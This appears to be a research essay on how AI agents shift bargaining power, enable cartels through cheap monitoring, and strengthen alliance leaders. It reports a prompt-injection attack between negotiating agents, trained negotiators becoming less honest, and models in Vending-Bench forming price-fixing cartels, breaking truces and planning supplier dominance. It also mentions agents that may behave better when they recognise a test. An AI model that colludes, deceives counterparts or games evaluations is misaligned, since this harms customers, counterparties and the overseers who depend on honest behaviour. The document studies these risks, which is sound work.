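In an earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Stronger models generally got better prices as buyers and as sellers, but the seller's model mattered more. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This may be partly because sellers knew the wholesale cost and buyers did not.

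Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that more capable models did not reliably get a larger share of the surplus. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models created more value and made fewer blunders. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. But Alibaba's leading Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to leading models from the other two companies. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model had a small edge. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

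Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it could not detect differences between developers. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided varying the opponent by testing 13 models against a simulated negotiator whose limits they knew. They also found that leading models almost always close a deal when one is possible, but differ in how much of the surplus they extract.

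In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience affected the division more than anything else did. The prompts told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round, and these settings explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced. A firm can therefore instruct its agent to act as if the firm were more patient than it is. But both agents knew the settings in the experiment, whereas a real firm would have to convince the other side that it was that patient.

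Private information sometimes hurt the AI agent that had it, though it should be among the most valuable things an AI delegate can have. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models bargain over rice, soap and other cheap goods, and compared the results with the Nash solution. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a seller who knew the buyer's limit kept only 29% of the surplus, while the uninformed buyer took 70%. When the buyer was the informed side, the seller got more. The uninformed side did better with all five models tested. It opened with a demanding figure, and the informed agent moved towards it.

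The informed agents made misleading claims about their own limits, but these did not move the price enough to help them. They also could not commit to a final offer, and in the cannery example, knowledge helped only when its holder could make that commitment.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate car purchases with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither had a list. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities early on, but it tended to accommodate them without asking for enough in return. Making agents state a concession and a demand before every offer did not make deals more efficient.

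Some models also ignored their outside options. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the sale of a house that the seller valued at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000. People given this task typically settled at $230,000, the even split. Four small OpenAI models usually settled closer to the seller's limit. The experimenters then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, but prices mostly didn't shift in favor of the stronger side. GPT-4o-mini, given details of the house, had a median price of $225,000 in all six situations, whether the buyer or the seller was stronger. A matchmaking tool that found it a better alternative would not have improved its price. These models were small even for 2025, so the result is weak evidence about how the best delegates available to a state or large firm would bargain.

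Some AI agents waste their bargaining advantages, but training can change this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus. A trained seller moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the method that produced the 47% shift, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so on average the buyer lost money by dealing. The trained agents also became less honest, although nobody had rewarded them for lying. Each training run took at most a day on eight processors. These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but they suggest that an actor could train a ruthless negotiating agent without a frontier laboratory.

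One side may also be able to learn the other's secrets by tricking its AI agent. The same Chinese report describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School. In one of them, an agent got its counterpart to reveal private information through prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the other agent would obey them. An agent that learned its victim's reservation price this way could make the 80–20 final offer. Pettit would count the trick as interference if it misrepresents the victim's options, though it would not be coercion because it involves no threat.

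### From prices to crises

Nobody in these markets can make a threat like Arden's. A buyer who rejects the price keeps the money and is no worse off. Experiments on consumer prices are therefore evidence about outside options and secrets, but not about coercion between states. States also have fewer alternative partners than shoppers and weaker courts to enforce their deals, and their officials would presumably read a treaty before signing it. But states, like shoppers, would probably struggle to notice a weak delegate, because they never see the treaty a better delegate would have negotiated.

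Simulations of diplomacy come a little closer. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents for six countries negotiate tariffs and market access, and a simulated economy then carries out the deals they sign. A concession to one country affects the others. For example, if a country promises one supplier 30% of its imports of some good, the other suppliers have to share the remaining 70%. Agents with ordinary step-by-step prompting reached agreement 75% of the time, but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on a measure of economic health once the deals took effect. An agent that adjusted its strategy to the results of past deals scored 68.8. Over 20 rounds, the adaptive agent's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that could not carry lessons from one round to the next ended at 65.2. This suggests an advantage for whoever negotiates most often and keeps the records, although Kong and colleagues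 stress that their economy is stylised and does not predict anything about real countries.

Other researchers have put models in charge of simulated states that can threaten each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses such games to test theories of international relations, without claiming that models behave as states do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

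Threats mostly failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18% of those that involved at least the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The models could choose from eight forms of concession, but none ever did, even when losing. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return to the starting line.

The cannery example shows how this would affect the value of a threat. Arden gets 60 million if Calder gives in, 20 million if the talks collapse, and 50 million if it never threatens. The threat is worth making only if Calder gives in more than three-quarters of the time. If Calder gave in a quarter of the time, Arden would average 30 million, even if carrying out the threat cost nothing. This is only an illustration, because de-escalation in Payne's games is not the same as accepting a demand. But it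 shows that an AI skilled at making threats could leave both sides worse off if the other side's AI never gives in.

Payne also concludes that conflict speeds up when both sides find each other credible, but the evidence is thin. Two copies of Claude, which trusted each other's signals, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. But two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, used them on the first, and two copies of GPT-5.2, which did, played for 40 turns. The finding that a reputation for restraint invites pressure is better supported. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held more nuclear power than its rivals but lost every time, because they had learned that it would not use it. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. A state that tested GPT-5.2 as its delegate only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it would act under one.

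Models can also give different advice about the same situation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, putting every prompt to each model five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A government that asked only once might get a confident recommendation to make a threat, with no sign that another run could have advised against it.

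## How cheap monitoring helps firms form cartels

Arden threatened Calder to win a larger share of one deal, whereas the members of a cartel threaten each other to keep a deal going. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high instead of competing, so their customers pay more. Every member has a reason to cheat, so whether the cartel lasts depends largely on how quickly the others find out. AI monitoring could let them detect cheating at almost no cost.

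### Why members cheat

Suppose the fish dealers in Arden's capital agree to charge restaurants 12 dollars a kilo for cod, when competition would bring the price down to 8. A dealer who secretly offers some restaurants 11.50 gains a lot of business and gives up little on each kilo. If enough dealers do this, the price falls back to 8. The dealers cannot sue each other for cheating, because courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements. They can only punish a cheater by starting a price war, and they cannot do that until they notice the cheating.

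*A Theory of Oligopoly* (George Stigler, 1964) treats secret price cuts as the central problem for any cartel. A firm rarely sees what a rival charges a particular customer, so it has to guess from its own sales whether the rival is cheating. When a dealer loses several regular customers, the cause may be a cheating rival or chance. Stigler pointed out that governments sometimes solve this problem for the cartel. When a public buyer reads out all the sealed bids, the bidders learn at once who undercut whom.

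*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot tell cheating from bad luck. The firms see only the market price, which falls if a member sells too much but also if demand drops. To deter cheating, they start a price war of limited length whenever the price falls below a certain level. No firm in the model cheats, so these wars punish firms that did nothing wrong, but without the price wars cheating would be profitable. Better data would let a cartel avoid many of them, and its customers would lose the resulting periods of low prices.

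### How many firms a cartel can hold

Suppose *n* equal firms share a total profit of *M* each period. The discount factor *d* is what a dollar next period is worth today, so if *d* is 0.9, next period's dollar is worth 90 cents. A member that stays loyal forever earns, in today's money,

*M*/*n* × (1 + *d* + *d²* + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − *d*)).

A cheat cuts its price by a cent, takes the whole market, and earns *M* each period until the others notice after *L* periods. A permanent price war then wipes out everyone's profit. The cheat's total is

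*M* × (1 + *d* + … + *d^(L−1)*) = *M*(1 − *d^L*) / (1 − *d*).

A firm earns at least as much by staying loyal as by cheating if 1/*n* is at least 1 − *d^L*. The cartel therefore holds if *n* is at most 1/(1 − *d^L*).

If *d* = 0.9 and total profit is 100 per period, a firm that cheats for four periods before the others notice earns 100 + 90 + 81 + 72.9, or about 344. Loyalty is worth 500 to each firm in a cartel of two but only 333 in a cartel of three, so the cartel can have at most two firms. If the others notice after one period, a cheat earns only 100. Loyalty is worth exactly that to each of ten firms earning 10 per period, so the cartel can have up to ten. The limit is five firms if detection takes two periods and three firms if it takes three periods.

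The delay before rivals notice cheating matters in calendar time, however often the firms change their prices. If money loses a tenth of its value over a year and rivals notice cheating within a day, the formula allows a cartel of more than 3,000 firms. No such cartel exists, because thousands of firms would also have to agree on a price despite having different costs, and would have to keep newcomers out. Real price wars also rarely destroy all profit or last forever, so cheating is less costly than the formula assumes. Cheap monitoring removes one obstacle to cartels, though Stigler thought it was the most important one.

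### Danish concrete

In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Until then, suppliers had given customers discounts that rivals could not see. The authority wanted to promote competition by letting buyers compare prices.

Instead, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the published grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a capacity shortage explained much of the rise. The more likely reason is that suppliers could now see each other's discounts.

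This evidence covers one product in one small country. Concrete also suits collusion unusually well, because suppliers sell much the same product and it sets too quickly to be transported far. But buyers received the same figures as sellers and would be expected to use them to bargain harder. Any gain they made from this was smaller than the sellers' gain from watching each other. Giving everyone the same monitoring tool may therefore still favor the side better placed to use it.

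### From Q-learning to language models

The Danish suppliers understood how to use the figures, but Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that software could learn to keep prices high without being told to. Their programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. In simulated markets, pairs of these programs learned, without exchanging messages, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a price cut before returning to high prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to an explicit agreement. Fish and colleagues later found the same tendency in large language models, under many different wordings of the instructions.

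Both groups mostly tested sellers that used the same kind of software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. They first extended the theory to rivals who may miss a price cut. Let *g* be what a firm gains by cheating for one period, *h* what it loses in each period of the price war that follows, and *r* the chance that its rival notices. The firm keeps colluding if its discount factor is at least *g*/(*g* + *rh*). If *g* and *h* are both 10, the firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 when its rival always notices, and at least 0.8 when the rival notices only one cut in four.

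Each firm's temptation to cheat on the cartel depends on how likely its rival is to notice. A seller with poor data therefore weakens the cartel mainly by tempting the others to cheat, and a well-informed member might gain by sharing its data with that seller.

The experiment used an open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each seller's product cost $1 to supply. Every round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, then chose a price, explained it and wrote a plan for later rounds. Nobody gave the agents the demand formula or told them to collude. The prompt made an agent patient by setting its discount factor at 0.95, or short-sighted by setting it at zero. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues ran each version of the experiment ten times.

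With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47, and the price that would maximize their joint profit is $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's past prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | +2% |
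| Patient agent and Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | +8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | +3% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | +21% |

Two patient agents raised prices nearly three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and their explanations often mentioned avoiding a price war. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the cartel mostly failed to form. In one such run, the uninformed agent stayed at $1.60 when the other tried a higher price, and the informed agent then undercut it at $1.55. Q-learners also failed to respond when the language model tried to keep prices steady.

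Adding sellers made collusion harder, but even five sellers were not enough to bring the market back to competition. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives lower competitive prices for larger groups, about $1.37 for three sellers and $1.31 for five. Five agents charging $1.51 were therefore about 15% above the competitive level, not 3%, even though their prices never settled. Three agents charged $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, so they colluded perfectly. Four agents took 542 rounds to converge, compared with 208 for three.

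A gap in ability between the models did not protect customers. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version took more than twice as long to converge as two equal agents, but ended at almost the same price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. After the smaller model settled at around $1.80, the larger one moved to $1.75, which was low enough to take extra customers but not to start a price war. By the paper's demand formula, the larger model would then earn about 15% more than the smaller one.

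Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, running each version five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Unequal access to data had nearly ended collusion between the older agents, but here it only lowered the figure to 42%. One possible reason is that a better model can infer its rival's price from its own sales, as Stigler's firms did. If so, limits on data sharing will protect customers less as pricing agents improve.

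The newer agents were not especially good at running a cartel. Their average price of $2.31 was well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, it earned them only about 7% more profit than competition would have, while customers lost far more than the sellers gained.

An instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, lowered the price almost to cost in most versions. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it depends on the seller wanting to add the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether the seller had. Evidence from real markets is also still scarce. They cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, whose margins rose with pricing software only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

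### Vending machines that agree on a price

Unlike the agents in those experiments, the models in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, can talk to each other. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location, and its task is to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. In an early 2026 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel. Its rivals were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude, according to Inc. The price of bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reports, and the model congratulated itself on its coordination.

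Among later models, collusion varied widely from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier versions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. GPT-6 Sol did not collude in the Opus 5.5 games either, and it won three of the four. Developers can evidently build profitable agents that refuse to fix prices. But a firm that wants a cartel can still choose a different model, and updating a model may introduce price-fixing that the firm didn't want.

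The models formed these cartels easily but had trouble maintaining them. In a game Reece (2026) describes, citing TechCrunch, all the models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers all went to the cheapest machine, a one-cent cut would triple a seller's sales in a group of three and lower its margin from 65 cents to 64. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

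Fable 5 planned a more lasting arrangement in which it would become a competitor's wholesale supplier, making the competitor dependent on it and letting Fable 5 dictate the price. That would go beyond collusion, because a supplier that can cut a rival off at will dominates it. Such a supplier also has much less need to watch for secret discounts.

### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells the most widely used commercial software for setting rents in American apartment buildings. Landlords gave it private records of applications, signed leases, renewals and vacancies, and its software used this data to recommend prices to them and their competitors. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants.

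The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that the software restrained competition between landlords by pooling confidential data and steering rivals towards similar prices. For example, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but could recommend one above the matching ceiling. Software with such a floor rarely suggests the secret price cuts that Stigler's cartel has to catch after they happen.

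Landlords could reject the recommendations, so the arrangement was looser than a classic cartel. RealPage's lawyer, quoted by ProPublica, said the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors cited a landlord who had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, but that one example does not show what would have happened to the rents without the software. The case settled before a trial could test either account.

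Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from narrow exceptions. One lets it use data from a building in a different metropolitan area when a building has too little history. RealPage may still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Its existing models may not treat areas within a state differently, and new ones may not treat areas within the country differently. Landlords must set their own limits on price changes, and the software must let rents fall below the floor by as much as it lets them rise above the ceiling. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

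The limits on location data probably do more to prevent collusion than the 12-month delay. If firms value a dollar a year from now at 90 cents today, the cartel formula still allows ten firms to collude when detecting a rent cut takes a full year. But landlords must know which rival cut its rents to punish it, and statewide data will not identify the nearby building that did.

The settlement still lets the software use public data, including the rents that competitors advertise. Landlords can offer private discounts below those rents, much as Danish concrete suppliers could before 1993, which should preserve some competition. However, the agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments colluded using only past prices, so better software may be able to do the same with advertised rents where these are close to what tenants pay.

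RealPage's settlement with the federal government included no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). A judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). In October, another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate case that renters brought against RealPage and many large landlords (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). Other cases continue. A group of states has told the court that the federal deal does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and a judge in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 date for that city's trial.

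### What the law covers

American law offers more protection against shared pricing software than against agents that independently learn to collude. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it does not stop a firm from watching its rivals' prices and deciding on its own to match them. Even shared software is not always illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

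Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has explicitly prohibited using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The law covers algorithms that use public or private data about competitors. Since December 2025, New York has restricted landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

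Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. In *Eturas* (2016), the leading case on shared software, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm cannot escape liability by blaming an algorithm for its prices. But if each firm buys its own pricing agent, and the agents learn from public prices to avoid price wars, it is hard to point to any agreement or contact between the firms. Neither American nor EU law clearly forbids this kind of coordination.

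The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age* (2025) describes regulators shifting their focus from what firms intended to the effects of their conduct. This would close the gap, but it requires knowing what the competitive price would have been. Keppo and colleagues could calculate that price because they had invented the market. A court ruling on rents or air fares would have to estimate it, and might punish firms whose prices rose for ordinary reasons. An authority could instead test a firm's pricing agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known, although an agent that recognized the test might behave better than usual.

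### Regulators have the same tools

Monitoring also helps the authorities. *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) describes a program, trained on patterns in the bids for Swiss construction contracts, that correctly classified more than 80% of tenders as rigged or honest. AI agents may also leave better evidence than executives do, because many write out their reasoning. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act and later moved towards similar coordination anyway. A record like that in a company's files would help a prosecutor.

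When cartels are rare, a program with 80% accuracy can flag more honest tenders than rigged ones. If 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and the program is right about 80% of each kind, it flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones. These results are good enough for deciding where to investigate, but not for convicting anyone. Firms can also stop keeping records of their agents' reasoning once they know that prosecutors read them.

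The cartel formula gives a rough idea of how likely the authorities would have to be to break up a cartel. Suppose they have a chance *q* of doing so each period, and members detect cheating after one period. The future is then worth less to a loyal member, and the largest possible cartel falls to 1/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). With *d* = 0.9, a 10% chance cuts it from ten firms to five. The authorities would need a chance of more than 25% every period to bring it back to two firms, the limit under slow detection. Heavy fines would lower that figure, but it would still be hard to reach if a period is a week or a month.

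Regulators therefore do not fully offset what firms gain from better monitoring. Members of a cartel know what they agreed and can watch a handful of rivals, while an authority has to search the whole economy for agreements it knows nothing about. Direct access to transaction data would help the authority, though the Danish case suggests that it should keep the data confidential. The confidential auditor that Forethought describes could report suspicious patterns to the authority without showing any firm its rivals' prices.

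### When the AI companies are the suspects

AI companies could also form a cartel. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* that a September 2026 antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of agreeing to slow development. The accusation does not prove that such an agreement exists.

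An agreement to slow down would resemble a cartel in limiting what competing firms produce, but it could also protect people outside the group, as a catch limit protects a fishery. The test for the fishing states applies here too. The pact is probably about safety if the companies slow down when safety tests go badly and speed up when they go well, but probably not if their pace depends on revenue or on how close a newcomer is to catching up. Even companies in a sincere pact would need to check each other's training runs, and detailed reports could also show them when rivals planned to release products and what they might charge. An outside auditor that reported only whether each company had kept its promise would give them much less information they could use to collude.

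AI companies might also unintentionally help other firms collude. If most sellers in a market use the same model to set prices, they resemble the matched agents that colluded most easily in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller experiments. A developer could make many markets more competitive at once by training its model to refuse price-fixing, as Opus 5.5 did. But a careless update could make those markets less competitive, and the sellers might notice only that their profits had risen.

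## Alliances enforced by a leading state

In a hegemonic bloc, one member does most of the monitoring, sets the terms and punishes anyone who leaves, whereas the members of a cartel monitor each other and any of them can start a price war. The other members of a bloc may go along willingly, because the leader often supplies something they could not supply themselves, such as protection. Cheap AI monitoring can hold both cartels and blocs together, but it also lets a bloc's leader demand more from the other members.

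### What better monitoring lets a leader demand

Suppose Arden, Borey and Calder make the world's best fish-finding sonar and agree not to sell it to a rival fleet. Calder could earn 10 million dollars by secretly breaking the pact and selling some. If Arden finds out, it will close its ports to Calder's fish, which would cost Calder 40 million. Calder keeps the 10 million either way, so if Arden's chance of finding out is *p*, Calder's expected gain is 10 − 40*p* million dollars. Calder would break even on average at 25% and lose money at any higher chance.

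Penalizing violations matters as much as detecting them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, likewise argues that under an international agreement to limit AI, states must believe that others will both detect a violation and respond to it.

Now suppose Arden buys satellite images and an AI system that reads customs records, and its chance of catching a secret sale rises from 25% to 90%. Arden can then forbid sales to many more customers, because Calder will obey as long as the sales it gives up are worth less than 40*p*, which has risen from 10 million to 36 million. If the pact's protection is worth 15 million to Calder, Calder will comply with any demand that costs it between 15 and 36 million, even though it would be better off if the pact had never existed.

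A right to leave would prevent this. If Arden only withdrew its protection from members that left, Calder would quit openly once the demands cost it more than 15 million, however good Arden's monitoring was. A rival bloc willing to take Calder in would limit Arden's demands in much the same way.

Sharing the monitoring system would be of limited help, because detection does not deter a state that gains more than its allies can make it lose. Suppose Arden itself could earn 30 million by selling sonar to the rival fleet, and Borey and Calder could cost it at most 10 million in return. Arden would sell even if the others were certain to catch it.

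### Why smaller states might want a leader

The best-known argument that a leading state should enforce cooperation is hegemonic stability theory, which grew out of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's 1973 book on the Great Depression. Kindleberger blamed the depth of the slump partly on the lack of a leader. Britain could no longer keep its markets open and lend to countries in crisis, and the United States was able to do so but unwilling.

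The theory treats stability as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose patrols against pirates cost 30 million a year and are worth 40 million to Arden and 15 million to each of two smaller states, Borey and Calder. Neither smaller state would pay for the patrols alone, but Arden would.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. Suppose a leading state, Arden, can run naval patrols for 30 million, and the patrols are worth 40 million to Arden and 15 million to each of two other states. A benevolent Arden pays the full cost and gains 10 million, while the others benefit for free. A coercive Arden charges the others 12 million each, which raises its own gain to 34 million and still leaves each of them a gain of 3 million. The seas are safe in both cases, so their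 safety does not show whether Arden is benevolent or coercive.

Snidal also argued that the theory fails if states can organise without a leader. Suppose Arden declines until the patrols are worth only 25 million to it. It will no longer pay for them alone, so under the simple version of the theory the patrols stop. But the three states could pay 10 million each, which would leave Borey and Calder 5 million ahead, more than they gained when Arden charged them. Snidal's formal models show that a hegemon's decline can produce a better result for the group as a whole.

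If small states can use AI tools to negotiate a cost-sharing deal and check that everyone pays, they have less need for a leading state, at least where that state does not control the tools.

Hegemonic stability theory led the study of international political economy in the United States for two decades before it faded, according to Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*. Gowa (2011), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, sets out three of its premises that critics attacked: that a dominant state would want free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that only a group with one dominant member would reliably provide it. The second premise seems especially doubtful for AI, because a supplier can cut a country off from its chips or models and can therefore demand money or obedience in return for access.

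The political scientist David Lake later gave leadership a better defence in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He argued that small states often grant a leader authority in return for order, and that this authority lasts only while they regard it as legitimate. He found that countries more subordinate to the United States, judged partly by how many American troops they hosted, spent a smaller share of their income on defence and joined American-led coalitions more often. These findings are consistent with small states consenting to be led, but states too weak to refuse might behave the same way.

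John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that a state that has just won a major war may do better to accept institutions that limit its power than to dictate terms. Its advantage will fade, and enforcing dictated terms takes a lot of resources. Accepting limits can persuade other states to join willingly and help the order last after the leader's power declines. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. But a leader can often undo its commitments. In 1971, President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, a central promise of the postwar monetary system, without consulting the allies that relied on it.

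### How Athens turned an alliance into an empire

The Delian League began by consent in 478 BC, when Greek cities that feared another Persian invasion asked Athens to lead them. Members met on the island of Delos, where they kept a common treasury, and each supplied either ships or money. Athens commanded the fleet, decided what each member owed and provided the treasurers.

Many cities chose to pay rather than serve. The Athenian historian Thucydides blamed them for what followed, since their money built up the Athenian navy and left them without ships or experience when they rebelled. Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC. Athens besieged it and forced it back in, although fighting Persia was still the League's purpose. A few years later, Thasos revolted in a dispute over trade and a mine, and it lost its walls, its fleet and the mine.

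Athens demanded more of its allies once they could no longer leave. In 454 BC it moved the alliance's treasury to Athens, and it kept collecting tribute after the war with Persia had largely stopped. Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents of silver. In 425 BC, during a war with Sparta, Athens assessed its allies at more than 1,460 talents, on the usual reading of a damaged inscription, though it may not have collected that much. Athens also improved its monitoring with a decree that required each city to send a sealed record with its tribute, so that officials could catch any courier who stole some of the money.

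The allies had votes, but envoys from Mytilene, which rebelled in 428 BC, said in a speech recorded by Thucydides that there had been too many voters to unite against Athens. A tool that helped the allies find a common position might have helped them more than another vote. But another speaker in Thucydides says that the common people in the allied cities were friendly to Athens, since it often backed them against local oligarchs. A government that consents to a leader, or rebels against one, may not speak for its people.

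### Export controls in the Cold War

From 1950 to 1994, Western countries and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced industrial technology from communist states. The United States dominated CoCom, but it never became an Athenian-style empire. It had no treaty, and members had to agree unanimously on which goods to restrict. Each government then licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders.

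In 1951, the United States passed a law to cut off American aid to countries that shipped forbidden goods, but presidents made exceptions because weakening an ally would have hurt the United States too. In 1957, Britain on its own dropped the stricter rules for trade with China, and others followed. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan withdrew the measure within five months.

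Detection was poor as well. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sales became a public scandal only in 1987, after an insider reported them. Better monitoring would have caught some of these deals sooner, but it would not have made Britain obey in 1957 or 1982, when it acted openly. CoCom's members controlled their own enforcement and the United States needed them, which probably did more to limit its demands than any self-restraint.

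### Chips that report where they are

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It needs allies for this because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that chip factories depend on. Both countries added their own controls in 2023.

American policy on chip sales to China has been unsteady, and allies that had given up sales of their own had no vote on the changes. The government banned the sale of an Nvidia chip to China in 2025, then dropped the ban after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied for the change, as Phenomenal World (2025) reports. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none. Security experts and former officials protested that the reversal endangered America's lead. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200,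 if the government got a quarter of the revenue. Congress was still arguing about the controls in September 2026, when Democratic senators pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

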